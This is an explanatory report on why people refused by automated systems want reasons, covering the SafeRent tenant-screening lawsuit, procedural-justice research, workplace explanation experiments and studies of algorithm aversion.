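# Why people affected by AI decisions demand explanations, and what satisfies them

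## Why people ask for reasons when a decision goes against them

Banks, employers, landlords and public agencies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job, a home or a benefit. The affected person is the person the decision is about, as distinct from the professional who uses the system or an outside observer. An adverse decision is one that refuses the affected person something or places a burden on them. People who receive one often want to know why. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied that wish since the 1970s, at first in courtrooms, police stops and workplaces where no computer was involved.

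In May 2021, more than two months after Mary Louis applied for an apartment in Massachusetts, the management company emailed her that an outside screening service had turned her down. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems, she needed a score of at least 443 from the service, SafeRent, and had fallen short. She got no further explanation and had no way to appeal. The National Consumer Law Center (2022), speaking for her side in the lawsuit that followed, said the score drew on debts unrelated to renting and ignored a housing voucher that would have paid nearly 70% of her rent. The suit alleged discrimination by race and income. Fortune (2024) reported that SafeRent settled in 2024 for more than $2.2 million and agreed to stop giving landlords the score in certain cases, including those of applicants with vouchers. The company admitted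 no fault (Insurance Journal, 2024).

If Louis had written back to ask why, she might have had any of four reasons. She might have suspected a mistake, and her lawyers argued that there was one, because the formula left out a voucher that pays most of the rent and so bears directly on whether the rent will arrive. She might have wanted to know what to change before she applied elsewhere, such as which debt to pay off and how many points that would add. She might have wondered whether the company had held her to the same rules as everyone else, a real concern for a Black woman facing a formula she could not see. And she might have wanted somebody to treat her as a person owed an answer. One reply rarely covers all of this. Advice to pay down her credit card would be useful for the next application, but it would not have told her that the voucher was missing.

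*When People Ask "Why" Questions* (Wong and Weiner, 1981) reports five experiments on the questions people ask themselves after real and imagined events. People were most likely to look for a cause when an outcome was both bad and unexpected. They tended to ask about causes within themselves after a failure and about external causes after a success. If this also holds for automated refusals, a rejected applicant will tend to ask what was wrong with her before she asks what was wrong with the decision.

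Philosophers have tried to explain why the wish for reasons deserves respect. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) gives an early example from Washington, D.C., which introduced a model in 2009 to score its teachers and used the scores when deciding whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain the results, and Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher there, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh bases her case on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to present one's interests to decision makers, adapt one's conduct to the rules, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes. Accountability also helps people plan, because it makes sense to spend two years qualifying for a job only if one can count on errors being corrected at the end. The argument applies to institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid,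 and to opaque paper bureaucracies as much as to algorithms.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue against a general right to an explanation, which they think is often unnecessary, unworkable or badly aimed. Their objection is strongest when the goal is to catch errors, since someone other than the applicant may be better placed to catch them. It is weaker when the applicant wants an explanation because the decision was about her.

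When people can ask anything about a system, they ask about more than how it works. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people question a researcher about one of two systems before voting on whether to adopt it. One was an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' prospects and the other was a health wristband for older people. Participants who saw high risks wanted to know what the institution intended by introducing the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Nobody in the study had just been refused anything, so it is better evidence about what people want from a system than about what they want after a refusal.

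### Four kinds of justice

Fairness researchers use four terms that roughly match these wishes. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) defines them in a meta-analysis of 183 studies.

Distributive justice is the fairness of the outcome. In 1965, the psychologist J. Stacy Adams proposed that people judge it by comparing the ratio of what they got to what they put in with the same ratio for someone else. A rejected applicant with the same income and rental record as the neighbour who got the flat will find the two ratios unequal. People may also use other standards, such as equal shares or need.

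Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision was made. Interpersonal justice is being treated with politeness, dignity and respect. Informational justice is being given honest and adequate reasons. It has a special place among the four because outsiders learn what the procedure was through the reasons they are given. Without reasons, Louis could hardly judge whether the screening had been fair.

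People's ratings of the four kinds of fairness overlap heavily. Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, reports typical correlations in the .50s between ratings of outcome and procedure, and in the .60s between ratings of procedure and reasons, where 1 would mean that the two always move together. Researchers who ask only "was this fair?" therefore cannot tell which kind of fairness affected the answer.

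For procedures themselves, the standard list comes from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who in 1980 named six criteria:

- Consistency: the same rules for everyone, and from one month to the next. A landlord who demands 443 points from one applicant and settles for 420 from another breaks it.
- Bias suppression: no favourites, and no stake in the result. A screening firm that earned a fee for every rejection would fail here.
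- Accuracy: the decision maker collects correct information and uses it. Leaving out a voucher that covers most of the rent is a plain breach, if the plaintiffs had their facts right.
- Correctability: some way exists to undo a bad decision. Louis had none.
- Representation: the people affected get to put their concerns. A benefits officer who hears a claimant before stopping a payment meets this criterion.
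- Ethicality: the method respects ordinary moral standards. An employer who secretly reads applicants' private messages violates it, however well the messages predict performance.

Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, tested such criteria on 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven things contributed independently to their sense that the authorities had acted fairly, including honesty, effort to be fair, the chance to state one's case, the quality of the decision and opportunities to correct errors. Consistency was not one of the seven, although four earlier studies had found it the most important of Leventhal's criteria. A likely reason is that people seldom know how other people's cases were handled. Only a third of the respondents knew of a recent experience among family, friends or neighbours with which to compare their own. An applicant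 who wants to know whether a company applied its rules evenly usually cannot observe this for herself.

### Two accounts of why procedure matters

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker started this field in 1975 with experiments on settling disputes. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning the chance to present one's evidence and arguments. Their participants were willing to give up control over the decision as long as they kept control over the process. Later researchers use the term "voice" for this chance to state one's case to the decision maker.

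Thibaut and Walker explained the finding instrumentally. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, summarises the instrumental account as the view that people value fair procedures because they produce fair outcomes. Someone who has handed the decision to a judge can still improve her chances by speaking.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation in 1988, called the relational account. People learn about their standing in a group from how an authority treats them, and they care about this whatever the outcome. They look for neutrality, for signs that the authority is trustworthy, and for the courtesy and attention that show they are full members.

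In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to informal, non-binding arbitration. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases as people chose the hearing instead. MacCoun reports that litigants on both sides said in surveys that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or saving money. People can make their motives sound better than they are in such surveys. A finding from workplace conflicts is harder to explain with the instrumental account. Fair procedure did little to make people accept a supervisor's decision if they identified strongly with a minority and weakly with the wider society. Someone who only wanted a better result should care about procedure regardless of whose group is running it.

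Some evidence also supports the instrumental account. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people chose the procedure that promised the best result before a decision, and judged it by how well they were treated only afterwards. It may well be that people have both motives and that timing affects which one is more visible. An experiment from 1990 separated the two by letting some participants speak only after the decision had been made.

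The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict as the decision maker becomes more accurate. If a system wrongly refuses 10 applicants in every 100 and hearings catch half of those errors, hearings rescue five people. If it wrongly refuses only two, they rescue one, and if it makes no errors, they rescue nobody. On the instrumental account, demand for hearings and reasons should shrink along with the errors. On the relational account, most of it should remain, because denying people a hearing is just as dismissive when the system is flawless as when it is faulty. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes the relational side, arguing that even correct outcomes look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why a system acted.

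Two complications make this prediction hard to test. First, a person with purely instrumental motives has no cause to stop asking for reasons if she cannot see that the system has become more accurate, or does not believe it. People also often prefer a human's judgement even to that of an algorithm that does better, which researchers call algorithm aversion. So if people still demand reasons after accuracy improves, that does not by itself prove the relational account right. Second, "better outcomes" can mean correct ones or favourable ones, and an applicant whom the system has been approving by mistake has nothing to gain from greater accuracy.

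### Recourse, contestation, review and audit

How an affected person can use an explanation depends on whether she can seek recourse or contest the decision. Recourse means changing something about herself to get a better decision next time, while contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong and asking for its reversal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the two require different information. For recourse, she needs to know what she can change, for example that she would have reached the interview with one more internship. A discrimination claim usually depends on facts she cannot change, such as her race or age. Someone seeking recourse assumes the decision was sound, while someone contesting it starts out suspecting that it was not.

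In human review, a person with the power to change an individual decision re-examines it. An audit examines a system's results across many cases but doesn't give individuals a way to challenge a decision. Both are part of human oversight, which includes all the ways people monitor, correct or stop an automated system. Neither can replace the other. Huang and Grote observe that a model may perform similarly across demographic groups while one person still has a claim that it discriminated against her. And even if Louis had appealed successfully, the formula would have remained in place for the next applicant with a voucher.

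These protections vary by jurisdiction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, permits a fully automated decision that seriously affects someone, that person has the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. The United States has no general equivalent, but lenders there must give specific reasons for refusing credit, New York City requires bias audits and notice for automated hiring tools, and a Colorado statute will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) argues that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The legal scholars Edwards and Veale made the converse point in 2017, that an accurate explanation means little to someone who cannot use it to contest, correct or object.

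### Satisfaction, acceptance and protection

Studies of explanations and hearings report at least three kinds of success. Satisfaction is how the affected person feels about the decision and her treatment. Acceptance is whether she lets the decision stand. Protection is whether someone notices and corrects a wrong decision. Surveys of attitudes cannot measure protection, because it depends on facts about the decisions. Many studies conflate these three, but this report treats them separately.

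In a California survey that MacCoun describes, trust in the authority and fair treatment predicted whether people accepted a decision (coefficients of .46 and .32) far better than the fairness of the outcome did (.09). But all three only weakly predicted whether people complied (.12, .06 and .07). In federal arbitration, however, where accepting an award meant giving up a trial, litigants' choices followed their view of the procedure (.47) more closely than the size of the award (.20). These are correlations, so they leave some doubt about what caused what.

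*An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) found across 45 studies that the worse the outcome, the more people's reactions depended on how fair the procedure seemed. A procedure that seems fair can therefore help an institution deliver bad news, whether or not the institution is honest.

People can be satisfied with procedures that give them little protection. In Tyler's Chicago survey, 78% called the procedures very or somewhat fair, but only 33% knew of any agency where they could have complained about unfair treatment. More than half had got a result they liked, which may explain why few had looked for one. Of the people Schmude and colleagues interviewed, nine grew more confident in their vote after hearing explanations. Four reported understanding the system better, and six reported understanding it less.

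MacCoun tells of a judge who staged a hearing so that a plaintiff would accept a settlement. The lawyers in her injury case had worked it out with no clients in the room, and her lawyer worried that the plaintiff would refuse it unless she got a hearing first. So the judge dressed for court, brought her into a courtroom with no audience and had her testify from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement the lawyers had already reached.

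## Two experiments from before AI: being heard and being told why

In 1990, psychologists published two experiments on how people react to unwelcome decisions. In one, students could comment on a target an experimenter set for them. In the other, factory workers heard either a longer or a shorter explanation of why their pay was going down. People made both decisions, so feelings about machines cannot explain the results.

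### Speaking when it is too late

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) asked why people find a procedure fairer when they can voice their opinion. The instrumental account holds that people value voice only because it may change the result. If so, a chance to speak after the decision should not make the procedure seem fairer. The researchers gave 179 students a scheduling task, with a goal for how much work to complete. Some students had no say about the goal, others gave their opinion before the experimenter set it, and a third group gave theirs only afterwards, when nothing they said could change it.

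On a 5-point scale of procedural fairness, the students with no voice gave an average rating of 2.43. Those who spoke too late gave 3.15, and those who spoke in time gave 3.70. Speaking too late to affect the decision therefore produced more than half of the total gain (0.72 of 1.27 points), which is hard to explain on a purely instrumental account. That account does predict the further gain from speaking in time.

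The students also rated how much control they felt they had: 1.68 with no voice, 2.52 with late voice and 3.26 with early voice. The late speakers felt more in control than the silent students, although the goal was already final when they spoke. A defender of the instrumental account could say that they liked the procedure because they overestimated their influence.

To test this, Lind and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. If voice worked only by making people feel in control, then among students who felt equally in control, having spoken would make no difference to the fairness ratings, but it did. The feeling of control accounted for only part of the effect of voice, and the researchers concluded that both accounts are partly right. The size of the remaining effect is uncertain, because if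 the questions about control measured that feeling imprecisely, some of its influence would look like a separate effect of voice.

The design also has a confound. Only the students who spoke early got a lower goal than the experimenter had first proposed, so either their influence or the easier target could have raised their ratings. The comparison between late voice and no voice is more useful because neither group got a lower goal, and it favours the relational account.

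If a hearing raises fairness ratings even when it cannot affect the outcome, an authority can hold hearings just to keep people content. Lind and colleagues warned that authorities could use voice deceptively in this way. The judge who staged a courtroom scene for an injured plaintiff did much the same.

The psychologist Robert Folger found, however, that people who conclude a hearing was a sham can end up more resentful than people who never had one, a reaction known as the frustration effect. The late speakers showed no sign of it, perhaps because they had no reason to expect the goal to change. An appeals form does lead people to expect that the decision might change. But the frustration effect deters sham hearings only when people can detect them, and a claimant who objects through an online form has little chance of finding out whether anyone read the objection.

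### A pay cut in two factories

The second experiment took place at a company in the American Midwest that made small mechanical parts. After losing two large contracts, it cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants instead of laying people off. The company asked the psychologist Jerald Greenberg to help assess the effects, including any on theft. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, compared the two plants with a third where pay stayed the same. He chose at random which of the two plants with pay cuts would get the fuller explanation.

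At Plant A, the company president met the 64 workers for about 90 minutes and spent roughly an hour answering questions. The president showed them charts of the company's cash flow, told them that the cut would make layoffs unnecessary and would apply to everyone, and repeatedly expressed regret. At Plant B, a vice president met the 53 workers for about 15 minutes, told them that the company had lost contracts and that the cut would last ten weeks, and offered to answer "one or two questions" before catching a plane.

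Greenberg measured theft by shrinkage, the percentage of tools, supplies and other stock that went missing without a known reason. Staff from headquarters, who did not know the hypothesis, counted the stock every week for 30 weeks. Workers also rated the fairness of their pay on a scale from 20 to 90.

| | Plant A: full explanation | Plant B: brief explanation | Plant C: no pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
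| Stock missing during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Fairness of pay, before | 61.2 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| Fairness of pay, during | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |
| Fairness of pay, after | 56.0 | 57.4 | 58.0 |

The three plants' theft rates did not differ significantly in the ten weeks before the pay cut or the ten weeks after it, but during the cut each plant's rate differed significantly from the other two. Theft rose at Plant A too, so the explanation reduced the reaction but did not eliminate it. Workers there lost 15% of their pay, as did those at Plant B, yet they rated their reduced pay almost as fair as their old pay. The explanation seems to have changed their view of the outcome as well as of the procedure.

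Plant B's workers knew the true cause of the pay cut, but they lacked evidence for it, any sign that management had considered alternatives, time for questions, and an apology. Many refusal letters explain about as much as the vice president did. Greenberg had no plant where pay was cut without any explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the short explanation helped, hurt or made no difference.

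The biggest weakness is that each condition had only one plant. All ten of Plant B's weekly counts in each period come from one workforce in one town under one set of managers. Choosing between two plants at random does little to even out the differences between them. Greenberg acknowledged that Plant B's workers might have had laxer norms about stealing, or less faith in the promise that the cut was temporary. He showed that the plants were alike in their workers' age, education and length of service, in local unemployment, and in theft before the cut. That helps, but it doesn't rule out a difference that appears only under strain.

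The theft figures also cover whole plants, so nobody can tell who took what. Greenberg himself noted that some of the 12 people who resigned from Plant B may have taken company property when they left, in which case the thefts and the resignations are not entirely separate results.

It is also unclear from the factory study which part of the full explanation worked, because the two meetings differed in length, the speaker's rank, the evidence presented, the regret expressed and the time for questions. Workers' answers about how well their employer had explained their pay were almost unrelated to how fair they thought the pay was (a correlation of .07), which counts against the idea that information alone made the difference.

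The study is also consistent with both accounts of procedure. The president treated the workers as people who deserved an hour of answers, which fits the relational account. But the president also gave them reason to expect full pay in ten weeks and no layoffs, which would reassure someone who cared only about money.

Greenberg described explaining as a "totally free" way to cut the cost of theft. That is true for the employer, apart from the president's time. But the workers at Plant A took the same pay cut as those at Plant B, and the experiment gave them no way to dispute it. They were lucky that the explanation was honest, as far as Greenberg could tell.

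### Separating the reasons from the manner

In *Stealing in the Name of Justice*, Greenberg (1993) had 102 undergraduates do a clerical task in a laboratory and paid some of them fairly and others too little. He independently varied how sound the basis for calculating their pay appeared and how sensitively the experimenter treated them. The students also had an opportunity to take money that was not theirs. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, theft was highest among underpaid students when the basis for their pay appeared less sound, and likewise when the experimenter treated them less sensitively.

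Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, report that thorough information and concern for the person each improved people's reactions, and that people reacted best when they got both. This supports the distinction between informational and interpersonal justice. It also means that an institution can get part of the benefit of a good explanation by showing concern for the person.

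But a polite manner doesn't always help. In 2004 Skarlicki, Folger and Gee gave people a bad outcome together with a polite message or an apology that had no real content. These people thought the outcome more unfair, and suspected more manipulation, than people who got no message. Bobocel and Farrell had similarly found in 1996 that observers of a diversity policy thought it less fair when it came with an inadequate excuse than when it came with none. Greenberg's students may have reacted differently because he varied the quality of the information, while Skarlicki and colleagues left it out. These results also make it less obvious that placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but add no information, would calm someone who has just lost something.

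Shapiro and colleagues found in 1994 that the qualities of an explanation had more influence on how adequate it seemed when it was spoken than when it was written. They suggested that tone of voice and other cues help listeners judge sincerity. A written refusal from an automated system has none of these cues, so the recipient has to rely more on its content.

### Why reasons matter most when the news is bad

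Brockner and Wiesenfeld's main finding, that procedures matter more as outcomes get worse, is easiest to see when one decision hurts some people more than others. In 1994 Greenberg surveyed 732 clerical employees of a financial company that had just banned smoking at work. The more people smoked, the more their acceptance of the ban depended on how thoroughly and sensitively the company had explained it. During a year-long pay freeze at a manufacturer, good communication about the reasons made the most difference to the employees it hurt most. Among 106 academics who had submitted papers to a psychology journal, the quality of the editor's explanation mattered more to those whose papers were rejected.

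Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect because they thought the studies measured too many different things. A few studies found no such pattern, or the reverse. But *To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) later pooled 54 samples on explanations in particular and confirmed that explanations help more after unfavourable outcomes.

One reason is that people search for causes after bad and unexpected events, as Wong and Weiner had documented. Someone who has just got the flat has little reason to wonder why the landlord chose them. Folger argued more specifically that people feel resentment when they can easily imagine a better outcome and the procedure gives no good reason why they didn't get it. In a 1983 experiment, he and two colleagues changed the rules of a task so that all 60 participants lost out. Half believed they would have done better under the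 old rules, and the other half believed they would have lost anyway. Whether the experimenters gave a good reason for the change affected anger and resentment more in the first half. People who think they would have lost anyway have less to be angry about, even without a good reason for the change.

People's reactions also depend on whether they learn about the procedure before or after the outcome. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke tested both orders in experiments. When participants learned about the procedure first, it affected everyone's reactions, especially those of people with bad outcomes. When they learned about it second, it affected only people with bad outcomes, and more weakly. A refused applicant usually learns of the refusal before the reasons. On this evidence, an explanation can still help her, but less than if she had understood the procedure from the start.

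The general pattern has one exception, which concerns how people feel about themselves. Schroth and Shah (1993) gave participants good or bad results on a test of managerial potential and told them that the scoring procedure was either fair or unfair. As usual, a fair procedure made bad results seem more just. But the results affected self-esteem more when the procedure was fair. A likely reason is that someone who fails an unfair test can blame the test. If a lender's explanation convinces a rejected applicant that the scoring was sound, she may accept the decision more readily but think worse of herself, a harm that a survey about fairness would not detect.

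A fair procedure also does not by itself make people like the outcome. Folger and Konovsky's *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions* (1989) surveyed 217 employees of a manufacturing plant about their latest raise. Their satisfaction with the raise depended more on whether they thought the amount was fair, while their trust in the supervisor and commitment to the company depended more on how the supervisor had reached the decision. The questions that predicted trust included whether employees could find out afterwards why they got the raise they did and whether they could appeal. The employees had been at the plant for an average of five years and had an ongoing relationship to protect. Someone whom a lender has turned down once may have much less reason to care whether she can trust it.

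### Why excuses work better than justifications

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt also compared two kinds of explanation. In an excuse, the decision maker admits that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it, as in "we lost our biggest customer and had no money to pay you." In a justification, the decision maker accepts responsibility but denies that the decision was wrong, as in "we cut your pay so that nobody would lose their job." Both were associated with better reactions, including a stronger sense of justice, more cooperation and less retaliation, but excuses had the stronger effect.

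Explanations in general also made more difference when the stakes were high. PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press report on the analysis, gives hiring, firing and pay as examples. It reports that an adequate explanation reduced retaliation by about 43%. That figure is uncertain because many of the field studies in this literature ask employees whether they got an adequate explanation, and people who have accepted a decision may remember the explanation more favorably.

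The analysis rests on the theory that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. A good excuse shows that the decision maker could not have done otherwise, so there is nothing to compare. A justification leaves open whether the decision maker *should* have done otherwise. The affected person may not think, for instance, that saving other people's jobs was worth a sixth of her wages. Gary Charness, an economist at UC Santa Barbara, drew a similar lesson from a study of workplace retaliation, warning managers that the risk of it is high when employees see the harm as "a conscious management choice".

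It is perhaps not worrying that denying responsibility works best when the excuse is true. A worker who learns that the company really had no money has learned something relevant and can reasonably be less angry. But the studies measure whether people believed the excuse and how they reacted, so a false excuse that people believe should work just as well. An excuse also leaves the affected person with less to contest. If a lender tells her that it rejected her application to limit defaults, she can reply that her record is good or that the policy is too strict. If it instead tells her that it didn't control the decision, she has to find out who did.

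Automated systems make this kind of excuse easy to make. Mary Louis's management company attributed her rejection to the screening service, although it was the housing side that relied on the service's score. The lawsuit shows that this didn't satisfy her, but one lawsuit can't show how many other applicants got a similar message and took no further action.

Excuses also have to be believable. Both of Greenberg's factory speeches contained one. The president told Plant A that management had considered every option and "nothing was feasible", and he showed charts to support this. The vice president told Plant B that such cuts were "an unfortunate fact of life" in manufacturing and offered no evidence. Workers at Plant B were still upset, which suggests that blaming circumstances isn't enough by itself.

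Some evidence points the other way. Conlon and Murray (1996) studied how companies answered customers who had written to complain. Customers responded better to replies that accepted responsibility, such as apologies and justifications, than to replies that denied it, and an apology combined with a justification did better than either alone. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that the stage of the dispute may matter. An excuse can work while people are still deciding whom to blame, but by the time they write a letter they have usually decided. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, people who take the trouble to ask why a system refused them may also have decided already, and a reply that denies responsibility may no longer help.

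Excuses can also hurt the person who makes them. In a 1998 study, participants imagined a manager who turned down their request. When he shifted the responsibility to others, they found him friendlier but a weaker leader.

Finally, whether people believe an explanation depends partly on what they already think of the institution. Rousseau and Tijoriwala (1999) studied nurses in a hospital that was reorganising their work. Nurses were more ready to accept management's reasons if they had a good relationship with the hospital and if their colleagues accepted those reasons. Davidson and Friedman (1998) found that an excuse did not reduce the sense of injustice among Black respondents who read about a manager's mistreatment of a Black employee. They attributed this to the respondents identifying with the victim and having experienced injustice themselves. The people with most reason to suspect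 discrimination may therefore be the hardest to satisfy with an excuse, even a true one.

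## When people resist a decision because a machine made it

Some people object to an algorithm deciding instead of a person, whatever the outcome and however good the explanation. Researchers have studied this reaction mostly in people who choose whether to use an algorithm for a task of their own. In a smaller group of experiments, participants judge how fair it is for an algorithm to decide about somebody, which is closer to the affected person's situation.

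### Forecasters who give up on a better model

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a human. In the first, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile among their classmates, from details such as test scores and work experience. A model built from past students' records also predicted each student's percentile. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would set their bonus for ten more students, which paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

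The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students, and 90–97% larger in rankings of American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even that 83% were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts, although in one of four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

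People lost more confidence in the model after seeing its errors than they lost in human forecasters after seeing theirs. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.0 on a 5-point scale among people who had seen neither its forecasts nor their own, and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's. People who saw their own, larger errors did not lose a significant amount of confidence in themselves. The pattern held when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. Unrealistic expectations may also contribute. In the airline task, people with no experience expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six exactly right.

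Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, then found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts a little. They told 288 participants that a model for predicting pupils' maths results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and let most of them choose between the model and their own judgement. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model without adjustments, and 71%, 71% and 68% chose it with adjustments of up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. People who could adjust the model also earned more, because they relied on it more.

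Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles can't do much to reduce an average error of 17.5. People seem to have wanted some control and cared little how much. This resembles Lind and colleagues' finding that letting people voice their views helps even when it is too late to change the decision. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) also list a desire for agency as one cause of the aversion.

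But all these participants were using the model, and a bad forecast cost them about a dollar. The forecasts were about MBA students. The students were in the affected person's position, but nobody asked them what they thought of being judged by a model.

These experimental conditions don't fully carry over to a rejected tenant. She can't adjust her own score by two points, and the closest she could get is a hearing or a human review. She also sees only the decision about herself, not the system's forecasts for 15 other people alongside the actual outcomes. If she thinks that decision is wrong, then in her view every decision she has seen the system make was a mistake. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a series of experiments on the same effect, finds that the aversion disappears as the errors people see get smaller, but a refusal she thinks is wrong won't seem like a small error to her.

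Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to accept an algorithm more readily when they can't see its errors or the algorithm itself, as often happens in doctors' offices. An institution that wants fewer complaints therefore has a reason not to mention that it used an algorithm.

### How strong the reluctance is

People aren't always averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to reconcile this with the evidence of aversion in a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to a human when they think the AI is more capable at the task and see no need for personal treatment. On average, people preferred AI when both conditions held (d =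 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and humans when either failed (d = −0.50, −0.63 to −0.37).

The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a d of −0.50 means that the machine scores 1 point lower than the human on average. If one person rates a human decision maker, another rates a machine, and ratings follow a bell curve, the human would get the higher rating about 64% of the time when d is −0.50. The machine would get the higher rating about 58% of the time when d is 0.27. With no preference, the figure would be 50%. These preferences are real, but many individuals don't share them.

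According to *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a press release from MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, but for skin cancer, patients often want a doctor even when an AI system is more accurate. They feel that the decision requires an understanding of their own circumstances.

Most decisions about loans, jobs, homes and benefits probably resemble the skin cancer case. A screening score may well predict unpaid rent better than a landlord's hunch, but an applicant may still want a person to look at her case. The forecasting experiments offer slight evidence of this. Participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but not at treating each state individually.

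It is less clear why people want personal treatment. One of the researchers speaks of a "psychological need to be recognized as a unique individual", which fits the relational account. But Mary Louis had an instrumental reason to want individual attention, because a person looking at her file might have noticed the voucher. The meta-analysis can't separate these motives. It also classified tasks using coders' ratings of how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personal treatment the task needed, and the participants may have had other considerations in mind.

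Study design also affects the results. In the same meta-analysis, appreciation of AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. People may therefore view AI more favourably as onlookers than when they have to decide whether to rely on it. Appreciation was also stronger when each participant saw only a human or only a machine than when the same participant compared the two. Someone refused by a machine usually has no human decision to compare with the refusal, so side-by-side comparisons may exaggerate how much she would mind.

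Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people across two decades of consumer research and found a milder average aversion (d = −0.21). They call consumers' resistance "rapidly evolving" and often an artifact of how researchers study it. Much of that research is older than everyday use of chatbots, so its averages are weak evidence of how people react now. Consumers can also often take their business elsewhere, whereas a benefits claimant cannot switch to another benefits office because she dislikes its software.

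### A day in robot court

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, studied decisions *about* a person. Their American participants read about John Smith, a fictional 25-year-old who lost his case every time. Depending on the version, he failed to get a $2,500 refund for a camera, had to stay in jail before his trial, or got the maximum sentence for manslaughter, 15 years instead of a possible five. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to understand. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, though they were judging John's case and not their own.

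In the first experiment, with 1,710 people, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. The gap was not significantly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera, although the prison sentence involved far higher stakes and called for moral judgement. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case and found a gap of 0.58 points. Based on the reported standard error, this is a Cohen's d of about 0.33, slightly below the average for tasks where people prefer humans.

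In the bail experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.30. Together, these gains roughly equaled the gap between human-run and machine-run procedures. Participants rated a machine-run procedure with both about as fair as a human-run procedure with neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting.

A hearing and clear reasoning improved the ratings of human judges at least as much as those of AI judges, so people still preferred the human court when both offered the same things. Machines compare well only with poor human procedures, but those are common. Some agencies, for example, decide claims on paper and reply with a form letter. If automation is cheap enough to give every claimant a hearing, people might reasonably prefer it to an official who never speaks to them. If an agency automated its decisions and also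 dropped hearings, people would rate it lower for both changes.

Oddly, even a hearing before a machine helped. John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. If people value voice because being listened to shows respect, speaking to a transcription program should offer very little of that respect. Perhaps participants thought the algorithm would decide better with more information, as the instrumental account suggests. Or, as Chen and colleagues propose, drawing on research on computers as "social actors", people may apply the rules of human conversation to machines even when they know they aren't talking to a person.

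The result for understandable reasoning should also be interpreted cautiously, because participants never saw any reasoning. They read that the decision followed a flowchart, and that John or anyone else could retrace it and see how much each factor had counted. So the ratings rose in response to an assurance that the decision was understandable. A real defendant would want to see the flowchart, and might like the procedure less once he traced his own case through it.

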